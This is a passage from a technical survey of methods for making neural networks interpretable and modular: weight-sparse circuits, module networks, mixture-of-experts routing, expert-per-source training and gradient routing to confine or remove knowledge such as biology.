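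The researchers then test the circuit with two ablations. To test whether the circuit is sufficient, they fix all nodes outside it at their average values and check that the model can still do the task. To test whether it is necessary, they fix only the circuit's nodes at their averages and leave the rest of the model running. The second ablation severely damaged the sparse models' performance.

### How one model closes a string

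The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It has to distinguish `("` from `('` at the start of a string and produce the matching mark at the end, however many tokens the string contains.

In the first MLP block, one neuron has a positive activation on both opening quotation marks, so it detects either kind. Another is positive on the double mark and negative on the single one, so the sign of its activation indicates the type.

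One attention head in a later layer does the remaining computation. An attention head multiplies a number from the current token, the query, by a number from each earlier token, the key. It then copies another number, the value, mostly from the tokens where that product was large. In this head, the detector neuron supplies the key and the type neuron supplies the value. The query is a positive constant, so the last token always attends to the opening quotation mark.

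To see this in numbers, suppose the query is 1, the key is 6 at the opening mark and 0 at five other tokens, and the value is +1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 elsewhere. The share of attention on the opening mark is

$$\frac{e^6}{e^6 + 5} \approx 0.99$$

so the head outputs about +0.99 after a double mark and −0.99 after a single one. A positive output raises the score of the double closing mark, and a negative output raises the score of the single one.

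The two neurons, the key and query channel, and the value channel have 41 edges in total, and this circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues checked the nodes on ordinary code and found that some, but not all, kept exactly the same meaning there. Parts of this circuit may therefore have other jobs as well, in which case they would not meet the standard of exclusivity.

Understanding a circuit this well can reveal how the model will fail. In another task, the model must close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list sits inside another. It decides by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 20 tokens give 0.1, the same as one open bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. Dense models of similar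 ability made the same mistake.

### Smaller circuits, weaker models

Gao and colleagues compared sparse and dense models that had the same pretraining loss, measured on ordinary Python code. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than the dense model's at any given level of task performance.

Setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of layers fixed improves this tradeoff. If the wider model has the same number of nonzero weights, both its predictions and its circuits improve, because those weights can be spread over more neurons, with fewer connections to each. Longer training improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

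Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and to run as dense models of comparable ability. Graphics processors get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and zeros scattered through a block save them no work. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units built for such blocks perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for everything else. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think models of this kind are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

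### Whether pruning finds what the model does

A circuit that can do a task on its own isn't necessarily the one the full model uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple English stories and largely reproduced the finding that their circuits are smaller, though the advantage was weaker on one of three tasks. Drori then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for the sensible version of the task, which used "he" and "she".

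Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The examples used for pruning always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by picking the opposite of the second person's gender. Pruning often left a circuit that used only this rule, which fails when both people have the same gender. The full model got 81 percent of same-gender cases right, so it can't have been relying on that rule alone. Some nodes also changed meaning once the rest of the model was switched off.

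Drori set ablated nodes to zero instead of to their averages, and acknowledges that using averages may have given more faithful circuits. The results are stronger evidence against the pruning method than against sparse training. Gao and colleagues say that their circuits fall short of a stricter test called causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with those from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that this should make no difference.

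How similar two circuits appear also depends on how researchers compare them. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained models with about 416 million weights to write steps of formal proofs, setting between 0 and 90 percent of the weights to zero. They found little overlap, sometimes close to chance, between groups of connections in circuits from a dense model and one with 75 percent zeros. The attention heads overlapped much more when a fixed rule broke ties between equally scored heads, but this overlap fell sharply when ties were broken at random.

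### Bridges to a dense model

Since sparse models take so much compute, Gao and colleagues also tried to use one to explain an existing dense model. They trained the sparse model together with bridges, one before each attention and MLP block. Each bridge has an encoder, which translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which translates them back.

Part of the loss penalizes translation errors. Another part requires that a computation can start in one model and finish in the other. In the direction from dense to sparse, it is

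$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dense}\to\text{sparse}} = \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\Big(y,\; S_i\big(f_i(h_i)\big)\Big)$$

where $h_i$ are the dense model's activations at block $i$, $f_i$ is the encoder, $S_i$ is the rest of the sparse model from that block on, and $y$ is the dense model's normal output. KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. A matching term covers the opposite direction.

The researchers then gave both models code with a double-quoted string. In the sparse model, they set the channel that recorded the type of quotation mark to its value for a single quote, and a bridge translated the change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. In a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, a similar change had the expected effect on the dense model, but a weaker one.

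These interventions show that the dense model's output responds to the translated directions, but not that the dense model reaches its answer by the same steps or has no other way of reaching it. Both tests used models with only four layers. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary and suggest that a sparse model bridged to a larger one could focus on a narrow subject, such as deception or refusal, which would require much less computing than explaining the whole model.

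### Testing weights one at a time

A circuit describes what some weights do for one task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked instead whether a single weight has a describable use across all the text a model normally handles. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. They then had a language model examine those places and write short Python functions as candidate descriptions of when the weight matters, such as "the token is a number".

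Let $L_0$ be the model's normal loss and $L_\varnothing$ its loss without the weight. For a description $f$, let $L_f$ be the loss when the weight is active only where $f$ is true, and $L_{\neg f}$ the loss when it is active only where $f$ is false. The two checks are

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{L_{\neg f} - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}$$

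A good description has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. Removing one weight, for example, raised the loss by 0.00042. Restoring it only at the words "import" and "from" undid the whole increase, and restoring it everywhere else undid none. To pass, a description needed a recovery of at least 0.75 and an inverse of at most 0.25, and it could apply to no more than half of all tokens.

The table gives the share of sampled nonzero weights that passed when tested on text not used to write the descriptions. A weight passes the strict test only if its average score over ten separate text samples was reliably high enough.

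| Model | One new sample | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, from Gao and colleagues | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, from Drori | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, from Drori | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which have the same architecture and training data. The share of interpretable weights is 12 to 31 percent in the paper's abstract, higher than the strict figures. The rates shift by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the descriptions, but the four models rank in the same order.

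Most nonzero weights in the sparse models failed the strict test. Some of these may have uses that a short rule about neighboring tokens can't express. When a weight passes, the rule describes when it matters but doesn't explain what it computes.

### Cheaper ways to get sparse circuits

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes two ways to reduce the compute this training requires. One is to develop better training methods, and the other is to extract sparse circuits from existing dense models. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach. It approximates a trained weight matrix as a product of two sparse ones, $W \approx AB$, which creates intermediate units that each connect to only a few inputs and outputs.

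Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small this way and, after some fine-tuning, reached a loss of 3.44. This took 20.6 million tokens of text, not counting the text used to train GPT-2 originally. A model trained with sparse weights from scratch reached 3.45 with the same number of nonzero weights (26.8 million), but took 2.88 billion tokens. In the model trained from scratch, removing the circuits for two of four language tasks did little or no harm, so those circuits weren't necessary. Yan and colleagues also tried larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, but replaced only one matrix in the largest.

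Limiting how many neurons can be active at once can also make them easier to label. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each MLP block had 8,192 neurons, of which at most 8 could be active at a time. A language model wrote a description of each sampled neuron and used it to predict whether the neuron would respond to new text. The predictions were right 87 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50 percent for guessing. In their 35 models, cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 without changing the loss required a block about 2.3 times as wide.

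### The network still chooses

Like wiring penalties, these methods don't assign a subtask to any component. Gao and colleagues found the quote detector by searching for it after training, and they had no way to choose in advance which neuron would detect quotes.

*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) comes somewhat closer by letting the designer name a behavior. The designer supplies pairs of prompts that look alike but have different correct answers. In each round, the method ranks the model's connections by importance for the behavior, cuts the least important, and trains a small set of added weights so that the remaining circuit reproduces the original model's output. The method keeps the cut only if accuracy falls by no more than 5 percentage points and general language ability stays within a similar limit.

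Across four behaviors and eight models of up to 4 billion parameters, the resulting circuits were smaller than those from the best method without retraining in 30 of 32 cases, by a factor of 8.1 on average. For a task like Drori's, which depends on tracking who did what to whom, the circuit had 24 attention heads, 17 of them with roles that earlier research had documented. A comparable circuit found without retraining had 61 heads. But the designer specifies only the behavior, and the importance scores determine which heads carry it out. The other connections are still present when the full model runs, and the training doesn't prevent them from contributing to the behavior.

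## Architectures with a separate module for each subtask

With sparse training, a designer has to search for the components afterwards. The designer can instead build a separate module for each subtask from the start, name it after that subtask, and fix which modules feed into which. The names do not affect the weights, so each module still has to be trained to do its subtask.

### A network assembled for each question

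Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, introduced a design that answers questions about images by building a different network for each question from a shared stock of modules. One of their questions is "Is there a red shape above a circle?" A grammar parser reduces it to its main relations, and fixed rules turn these into a chain of five modules:

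`measure[is](combine[and](attend[red], re-attend[above](attend[circle])))`

The two `attend` modules produce heatmaps of the image, one for red things and one for circles. The `re-attend[above]` module shifts the circle heatmap upward, `combine[and]` keeps the regions with high values in both heatmaps, and `measure[is]` outputs "yes" if anything remains. Answering "What color is the truck?" requires only `attend[truck]` followed by `classify[color]`.

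Training uses only images, questions and final answers. Andreas and colleagues stress that the module labels are a notational convenience, since `attend[red]` starts out no more sensitive to red than to any other color. Reuse pushes each module toward its assigned subtask. The same `attend[circle]` weights are used for every question about circles, in combination with many different modules, so a detector that responded to squares would cause errors on many of those questions.

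On a synthetic set of questions about colored shapes, Andreas and colleagues' modular network was right 90.6 percent of the time, compared with 65.3 percent for a conventional network and 63.0 percent for always giving the more common answer. When trained without the longest questions, it still answered 89.7 percent of them correctly. On ordinary photographs, the modules alone reached only 42.7 percent. Adding a sequence model that reads the whole question raised this to 54.8 percent, but it also allowed the network to answer some questions without relying on the modules, because such a model can guess that a bear is brown without using the picture.

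### Do the modules do what their names promise?

Andreas and colleagues judged the modules by looking at example heatmaps. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, measured whether each module produced the intermediate result that its name promises, a property they call faithfulness. In their first task, the network decides whether a sentence is true of a pair of photographs. "All the dogs are black" becomes

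`equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`

If there are two dogs and only one is black, `find` should mark both and `filter` should keep one. The counts are then 2 and 1, so the answer is "false". One network gave this answer even though its `find` module had missed a dog. It had merged the work of `find` and `filter` into one step.

In these networks an object detector proposes boxes in the image, and each module gives every box a probability of belonging to its output. For 536 examples, annotators drew the boxes that each module should have chosen. The faithfulness score, F1, combines precision (the share of chosen boxes that are correct) with recall (the share of correct boxes that the module chose):

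$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A `find[dogs]` module that marks both dogs and two cats has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. The highest possible average F1 was 0.89, because the detector sometimes proposed no suitable box. Subramanian and colleagues supplied the correct program for every sentence, so parsing errors did not affect the scores.

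| Version | Accuracy | Faithfulness (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| No modules | 71.7% | – |
| Counter with access to image features | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Counter that only adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Counter that also allows for overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with words isolated from their context | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| The same, with `find` and `filter` pretrained on labeled boxes | 69.6% | 0.36 |
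| The same, with both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The first counter is powerful enough to do the other modules' work. In one example, `find` gave meaningless probabilities for most boxes, but `count` still returned the correct answer, three. The second counter computes only $\sum_i p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability for box $i$, so it can be right only if the earlier modules are roughly right. But it counts an object twice if two boxes cover it, and twenty empty boxes at 5 percent each raise the count by one. The third counter corrects for this with fewer than 300 adjustable parameters.

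A different problem is that the pretrained encoder mixes information between words, so its representation of "car" in "red car" also carries "red". The `find[car]` module can then look for red cars, which makes `filter[red]` redundant. Blanking out the other words prevents this.

The most faithful version was 2.5 percentage points less accurate than the least faithful one, and still reached only about half of the possible faithfulness score. It did much better on common objects, with an F1 of 0.71 for finding dogs and 0.05 for finding safety pins.

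Subramanian and colleagues found a similar pattern in questions about paragraphs of text, such as which touchdown was the longest. Their faithfulness score falls as the modules put more probability on the correct passages, so lower is better. Using automatically generated targets to train the modules that find numbers and dates improved this score from 11.2 to 6.5 and raised answer quality slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. A version without modules for sorting and comparing had a faithfulness score of 8.4, because `find` then had to pick out the longest touchdown instead of all of them. In networks trained without example programs, adding an all-purpose module that could answer directly improved answer quality from 60.8 to 63.5 but worsened faithfulness from 6.9 to 9.5.

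Faithful modules did not always generalize better. When the training questions about text asked for maximums and the test questions asked for minimums, supervising the modules raised the answer score from 32.3 to 78.3. On longer or unfamiliar programs about photographs, however, the least faithful network tended to do best. Good results are also not enough to infer a division of labor. *THEIA* (2026) describes a network with four hand-designed modules that learns a logic with three truth values, but a tuned transformer that replaced those modules also continued to work on chains longer than those in training.

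### Why a learned router does not assign jobs

In a mixture-of-experts model, training chooses the modules as well as their weights. Each such layer contains several blocks called experts and a small router that scores them for every token. The output is

$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} g_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

where $E_i$ is expert $i$, $g_i(x)$ is the weight that the router gives it for input $x$, and the sum covers only the $k$ experts with the highest scores. A model can therefore have many parameters and use only a few of them for each token.

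Gao and colleagues note in their survey of interpretable designs that routing leaves a clear record of which experts processed an input. The record does not show what those experts computed. A designer also cannot reserve expert 3 for chemistry, for example, because the router and the experts learn together from the prediction loss, and the experts are as interchangeable as the clusters under a wiring penalty.

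Developers often add a loss term that spreads tokens evenly across the experts, so that no expert goes unused. This term doesn't make the experts specialize either. A router that picked one of four experts at random for each token would send each expert about a quarter of the tokens, but all four would train on the same mixture of text.

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested whether modules specialize when the data has an obvious division of labor. In their simplest task, the network receives two inputs and the number $c$ of a rule, and has to compute

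$$y = \alpha_c x_1 + \beta_c x_2$$

Each rule has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and there are as many modules as rules. Mittal and colleagues compared four designs: a single network, modules that set their own weights from all the inputs, modules whose weights depend only on the rule number, and modules that the researchers assigned to the rules by hand.

They measured idleness and specialization separately. With $R$ equally common rules, two of their measures are

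$$\text{collapse} = 1 - R \min_m p(m), \qquad \text{non-specialization} = 1 - \frac{I(m; r)}{\log R}$$

Here $p(m)$ is the share of the work that goes to module $m$, and $I(m;r)$ is the mutual information between module and rule, meaning how much one reveals about the other. Both measures are best at 0. For four rules they give:

| Routing | Collapse | Non-specialization |
|---|---|---|
| One module per rule | 0 | 0 |
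| A random module each time | 0 | 1 |
| Two rules share a module and one module is idle | 1 | 0.25 |

Random routing is perfectly balanced but has the worst possible specialization. The last arrangement leaves one module idle, but the others specialize fairly well.

Across about 20,000 trained models, the hand-assigned modules usually performed best, and their advantage grew with the number of rules. Modules that learned their own division of labor generally beat the single network, but often by a small margin. They specialized imperfectly and some were underused, and both problems worsened with more rules. Basing the weights on the rule number alone helped only a little. Training did not find the ideal arrangement, although it was available to all the modular networks. Mittal and colleagues did not tune each design or add a balancing term, so better training might narrow the gap. But real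 text seldom has such clean rules or a known number of them.

A September 2026 method tries to make the router group examples that teach compatible things. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Routing in Gradient Space*, start from the idea that two examples suit the same expert if their gradients point in similar directions, because one update then helps with both. They train the router to increase

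$$A = \sum_k \frac{\big\lVert \sum_m p_{mk}\, g_m \big\rVert^2}{d_k + \epsilon}$$

where $g_m$ is the gradient from a small group of examples $m$, $p_{mk}$ is the probability of sending that group to expert $k$, $d_k$ is the expert's total load, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Similar gradients add up to a long vector, and opposing ones cancel. Dividing by the load stops an expert from scoring well just by taking more examples.

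Suppose that three gradients have length 1. The inner product of two gradients measures how well they agree, and it is 0.9 for the first two and 0.2 for the other pairs. With two experts and $\epsilon = 0$, grouping the first two gives $(1 + 1 + 2 \times 0.9)/2 + 1 = 2.9$, and either other pairing gives 2.2. A method that only looked for conflicts would not favor any grouping, because all three gradients agree to some extent.

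On mixtures of five to eight text classification tasks, this raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points over training on the task loss alone. Li and colleagues also measured how much of each expert's gradient came from its main task. Their method increased this share, while standard balancing terms spread inputs more evenly across the experts but left the share almost unchanged. The experts still don't correspond to subtasks that a designer picked, and Li and colleagues note that examples from different tasks may usefully share an expert.

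Experts that appear specialized in a large model may not prove to be so when tested by ablation. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) examined Command A+, a language model with 218 billion parameters and 128 experts. Eight of these experts process each token, along with one shared expert. In a preregistered test, the study compared routing records with the effects of switching experts off, and most of the apparent modularity disappeared.

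### Assigning experts by the source of the text

If the router doesn't divide the data as intended, the designer can use labels to assign the data to experts. Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *DEMix Layers*, replaced every MLP block of a language model with eight experts, one for each source of text, such as court opinions, medical papers or Reddit comments. The model is trained in a single stage. Each token goes to the expert for its document's source, and all documents share the attention layers.

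A new document may have no label, so the model weights the experts by how well each has predicted the text so far. If the medical expert gave that text four times the probability the news expert did, and both started with equal weight, their weights become 80 and 20 percent.

Each expert predicted text from its own source better than any other expert did. To test whether knowledge of a source was stored only in its expert, Gururangan and colleagues removed one expert at a time and compared the remaining model with one that had never trained on that source. The table gives perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

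| Source | All experts | Its expert removed | Never trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| Medical papers | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 |
| Web pages | 20.9 | 27.3 | 25.4 |
| Average of all eight | 18.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 |

On average, removing the expert undid about five sixths of the benefit of training on its source. But in six of the eight cases, the model still did better than one never trained on the source, which suggests that the shared layers had kept some of what they learned from it. Gururangan and colleagues therefore say that removing an expert does not guarantee forgetting. They ran this test only on their smallest model, which has 125 million parameters per graphics processor.

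The experts increase the model's memory use but not its computation. The largest model has 7.0 billion parameters in total, compared with 1.3 billion for an ordinary model that takes equally long to train. At the smallest size, using the labeled expert lowered average perplexity from 19.9 to 18.4, but at the largest size the ordinary model did slightly better (13.6 against 13.8). On unfamiliar sources, the best single expert did much worse than the ordinary model (21.1 against 17.1), while a weighted combination of several experts did about as well (17.0). The model therefore generalizes best when it combines experts, which makes the division between them less distinct.

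### Experts that never see each other's data

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, removed the shared route by freezing everything outside the expert. Their aim was to let organizations contribute to a language model without handing over their data, and to withdraw later. Training has three stages:

1. The developers train a model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of public text.
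2. Each data owner makes a copy of the public MLP blocks and trains only that copy, plus its own row of the router, on 50 billion tokens of private data. The attention layers and the original blocks stay fixed but run alongside the copy, so it learns to work with them.
3. The developers put all the copies and router rows into one model. They can then adjust the router on public text that resembles the private data.

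In a test with four experts, omitting the fixed blocks from the second stage and dropping the related router refinements cut the average benchmark score from 46.7 to 38.8, close to the public model's 36.9.

During the second stage, each owner's private data changes only that owner's expert and router row, so deleting these removes nearly everything the data contributed. This training method is a simple case of restricting which data may update which weights. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news, while its performance on unrelated tasks barely changed.

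But removing data does not necessarily remove an ability. The public model scored 76.0 on news writing and the full model scored 80.7, so most of the ability did not depend on the news expert. In mathematics, by contrast, the public model scored 8.2 and the full model 48.5. Each expert also starts as a complete copy of the public blocks, so it probably keeps many of their general functions. The news expert is named for the text it learned from, and it may also do much that is unrelated to news.

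Keeping the data separate lowers performance somewhat. With four experts, the combined model averaged 47.8 after router adjustment. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on the pooled data scored 51.5 with twice the compute, and 46.3 with the same compute and half the data. The full version with eight experts has 37 billion parameters and uses 20 billion for each token, compared with the public model's 7 billion.

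### Experts modeled on brain networks

A document's source is only a rough guide to its subtasks. A solution to a physics problem, for instance, contains both arithmetic and facts about the world. *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (AlKhamissi, De Sabbata et al., 2025) therefore assigns experts sentence by sentence. It makes four copies of every layer of a pretrained language model, including the attention, and matches them to the human brain networks that support language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world.

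In the first stage, the researchers trained the experts on 3,055 examples with worked reasoning. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had labeled each sentence, and the sentence's tokens went to the expert matching that label. In the second stage, they froze the experts and trained only the router on the same examples. In the third, they trained the whole model on 939,000 further examples without any routing labels. The division among experts from the first stage largely remained, although nothing in the third stage enforced it.

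Removing the logic expert caused large drops on two mathematics benchmarks, while removing the social expert slightly improved scores on them. Some tasks in BBH, a varied set of reasoning problems, relied on several experts. Removing the language expert lowered scores on every benchmark, as one might expect if the other experts depend on it to process the text first.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also applied tests that neuroscientists use to locate these networks in people. The tests compare responses to two kinds of material, such as sentences and lists of nonwords. The test for demanding reasoning picked out units in the logic expert. The language test mostly picked out units in the language expert in early layers, but in the world expert in later ones. The social test was less successful, perhaps because it had only ten pairs of examples.

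The model matched or outperformed a version with the same four copies but no assigned specialties. The router uses only one copy per token, so the main added requirement is memory for four sets of layers. A variant with separate MLP blocks and shared attention did not specialize clearly at some sizes. AlKhamissi and colleagues did not test base models above 3 billion parameters.

### A slot fixes the interface

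When a subtask has its own module, the architecture determines what the module receives, what form its output takes and whether someone can remove it. The architecture can guarantee these properties. For example, if one block of the digit network from the first section receives only the left image, its output cannot depend on the right one.

The design does not determine what each block's output means. Suppose the left block has ten output units and turns on unit 4 whenever its input is a 7. If the adding layers learn to treat unit 4 as a 7, every sum will still be correct. But a person who corrects a misread digit by turning on unit 7 will get the wrong total. The block might also pass on details such as the slant of the handwriting, which is a form of leakage.

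Limiting what the next module can do can help keep a module to its assigned subtask, as it did with the counter that only added up probabilities. In the first section's example, if a fixed rule for addition replaces the learned layers and the same block reads both digits, only the correct reading fits all 100 digit pairs. In a language model, however, an expert adds a long list of numbers to the residual stream, and the later layers can learn whatever code the expert uses.

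## Choosing which training data may update which part

FlexOlmo confined each owner's data to one expert by freezing the rest of the model while that expert trained. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives similar control within a single training run. All examples pass through the same network, but the designer chooses which weights each example may update. The designer has to label data that involves the subtask, but in several experiments labeling part of it was enough.

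### Blocking the learning signal

To work out how to change the weights, training moves backward from the loss. For each unit $v$, it calculates how much the loss would change if the unit's activation rose slightly, adding up the effects that pass through each later unit $u$. Gradient routing multiplies each of these effects by a number $\alpha$, the mask, which the designer can set separately for every example:

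$$\frac{\tilde{\partial} L(z_i)}{\tilde{\partial} v} = \sum_{u} \alpha^{i}_{(v,u)}\, \frac{\tilde{\partial} L(z_i)}{\tilde{\partial} u}\, \frac{\partial u(z_i)}{\partial v}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $z_i$ is the $i$-th training example, and the tildes mark the altered derivatives. If every mask is 1, this is ordinary training. If a mask is 0, no learning signal from the example passes back along that connection. The masks don't affect the forward pass, so the network's output for the example stays the same.

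In practice, the designer masks only a few layers. Suppose a layer has two units with activations 2 and 5, and their masks for an image of a 7 are 1 and 0. The next layer still receives 2 and 5, but training on the image updates only the weights leading into the first unit, not those leading into the second. It can still change the weights leading out of the second unit, though a later version of the method prevents this.

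Cloud and colleagues first tried this on an autoencoder that compressed images of digits into 32 numbers. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of this code and 5 to 9 to the other, and added an L1 penalty on the code. To test the split, they trained a separate decoder on only the second half of the code. It reconstructed the digits 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. The data alone would not have produced this split, because without routing, a code learned from half of the digits also works for the other half, as the first section described.

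To remove a capability from a language model, they used a procedure called expand, route, ablate:

1. Expand: add new units with random weights to some of the layers.
2. Route: train the model from scratch. On tokens that involve the capability, reduce the learning rate of the original units in those layers, to zero or even below it, so that the new units do most of the learning.
3. Ablate: delete the new units, then fine-tune the model briefly on other data to repair the damage.

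The repair step can greatly reduce the damage that deletion does to other abilities. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, the researchers routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 MLP units in each of eight layers. Deleting these units raised the loss by 1.69 on a set of biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the model clearly used them for more than virology. After some fine-tuning on web text and an attempt to restore the knowledge with two of the biology texts, the loss was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion on biology, but only 0.03 higher on web text. Excluding the 20 routed tokens barely changed the biology result (0.17), so the units had also helped predict other tokens in those texts.

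### Absorption

A designer who can label unwanted data could also leave it out of training, which is known as data filtering. But filters miss some examples, and those train the whole network. Gradient routing can tolerate missing labels because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Routing the labeled examples creates features in the designated component that also help predict related examples without labels. This reduces the error on the unlabeled examples, so the rest of the network gets a weaker training signal to learn the same thing.

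In one experiment, they trained a model with 303 million parameters and routed the token "California" to one channel of the residual stream. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that channel also included "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Sacramento", none of which they had routed. Adding a number to this channel made the model write about California.

Another experiment compared ways to remove knowledge of stories that mention trees or forests from a small model trained on children's stories. The expand, route, ablate method removed more than filtering did when some of those stories were unlabeled, but it also made the model worse at other stories. When all of them were labeled, filtering was the most robust method.

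DEMix, which assigns each source of text to its own expert, showed no absorption in the same test. When only some of the forest stories were labeled, deleting the expert for forest stories improved predictions on those stories. That expert had trained only on the labeled ones, while the unlabeled ones had gone to the expert for everything else. An expert that never runs on an unlabeled example can't help predict it, so it can't absorb anything from it.

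### Removing knowledge with imperfect labels

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. In every layer, they designate a few attention heads and MLP units for the knowledge they want to remove. They block the gradients of the weights instead of the activations, which also prevents the outgoing weights from learning. What happens in training depends on an example's label:

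| Label | Forward pass | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted subject | Whole network | Designated weights only |
| Other subject | Designated weights set to zero | All other weights |
| None | Whole network | All weights |

Examples labeled as another subject prepare the model for ablation, because it has to predict them without the designated weights. Only 10 to 25 percent of the ordinary text needs this label, and the rest can stay unlabeled.

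Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. They designated one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP units in each layer, and left some of the Spanish unlabeled. After ablation, they compared the model with ordinary models that had trained on the same English and a known amount of Spanish. In one run, the model had seen 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens, but it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000. The ratio is

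$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.007$$

They call this ratio leakage. The term here refers to knowledge that ends up outside the designated component, not to extra information that a component carries. For filtering, the ratio is always 1, because the examples a filter misses are used in ordinary training. In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed at or below 0.02 with up to 40 percent of the Spanish unlabeled. Leakage was higher in smaller models, down to 8 million parameters.

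The team also looked for absorption in the gradients. They took a model trained with correct labels, removed all the masks, and measured how strongly new stories would change each set of weights relative to its size. Even without the masks, Spanish stories would mostly have changed the designated weights. The remaining weights would have changed almost as much for Spanish as for English. This fits poorly with the low leakage, and Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the changes matters as well as their size.

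For a more realistic test, they trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. An automatic classifier had assigned each article to one subject, so articles about medicine, for example, could still contain unlabeled biology. They compared their method with a weak filter, which dropped only the biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science. The table shows how much less compute an ordinary model would need to match each method's loss. Ideally, this figure is high for biology and low for all other subjects.

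| Method | Biology | Related sciences | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filters have negative figures for general subjects because the compute saved on biology was used to train on other articles. Selective gradient masking removed the most biology and kept much more of the related sciences than the strict filter, but it trained about 5 percent less efficiently on everything else.

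### How hard it is to bring the knowledge back

A model with a high loss after ablation can still hold most of the knowledge in its remaining weights, in a form that a little training can restore. To test for this, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each Wikipedia model on a mixture of biology and other text until its loss on biology matched that of the ordinary model. A model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that alters a finished model's internal activations on unwanted text, recovered after 13 million tokens of biology. The weakly filtered model needed 85 million, and both the strictly filtered model and the one with selective gradient masking needed 92 million.

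Selective gradient masking had left the routed model slightly worse overall, which might have slowed its recovery. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with filtered models that they had stopped training early, so that all the models started with similar losses on general subjects. This time the routed model recovered in about as many steps as the weakly filtered one, but its loss fell faster at first, which suggests that ablation had removed some of the biology knowledge only superficially.

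Even before ablation, the model was not good at biology. An ordinary model could match its performance on the subject with 85 percent less compute, so the designated weights had kept biology out of the rest of the network without learning it well. This doesn't matter to a developer who only wants to delete the knowledge, but one who also wants a version for vetted biologists needs designated weights that have learned biology well. Shilov and colleagues then added more designated weights and let biology articles update some of the shared weights. An ordinary model could now match the new model on biology with 30 percent less compute before ablation, and still with 88 percent less afterwards.

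### One model with several removable modules

Roland and colleagues designed gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM, to serve both purposes. Beside the MLP block in each layer, which they call the core, they place a smaller auxiliary module for each specialized domain. The layer's output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i=2}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

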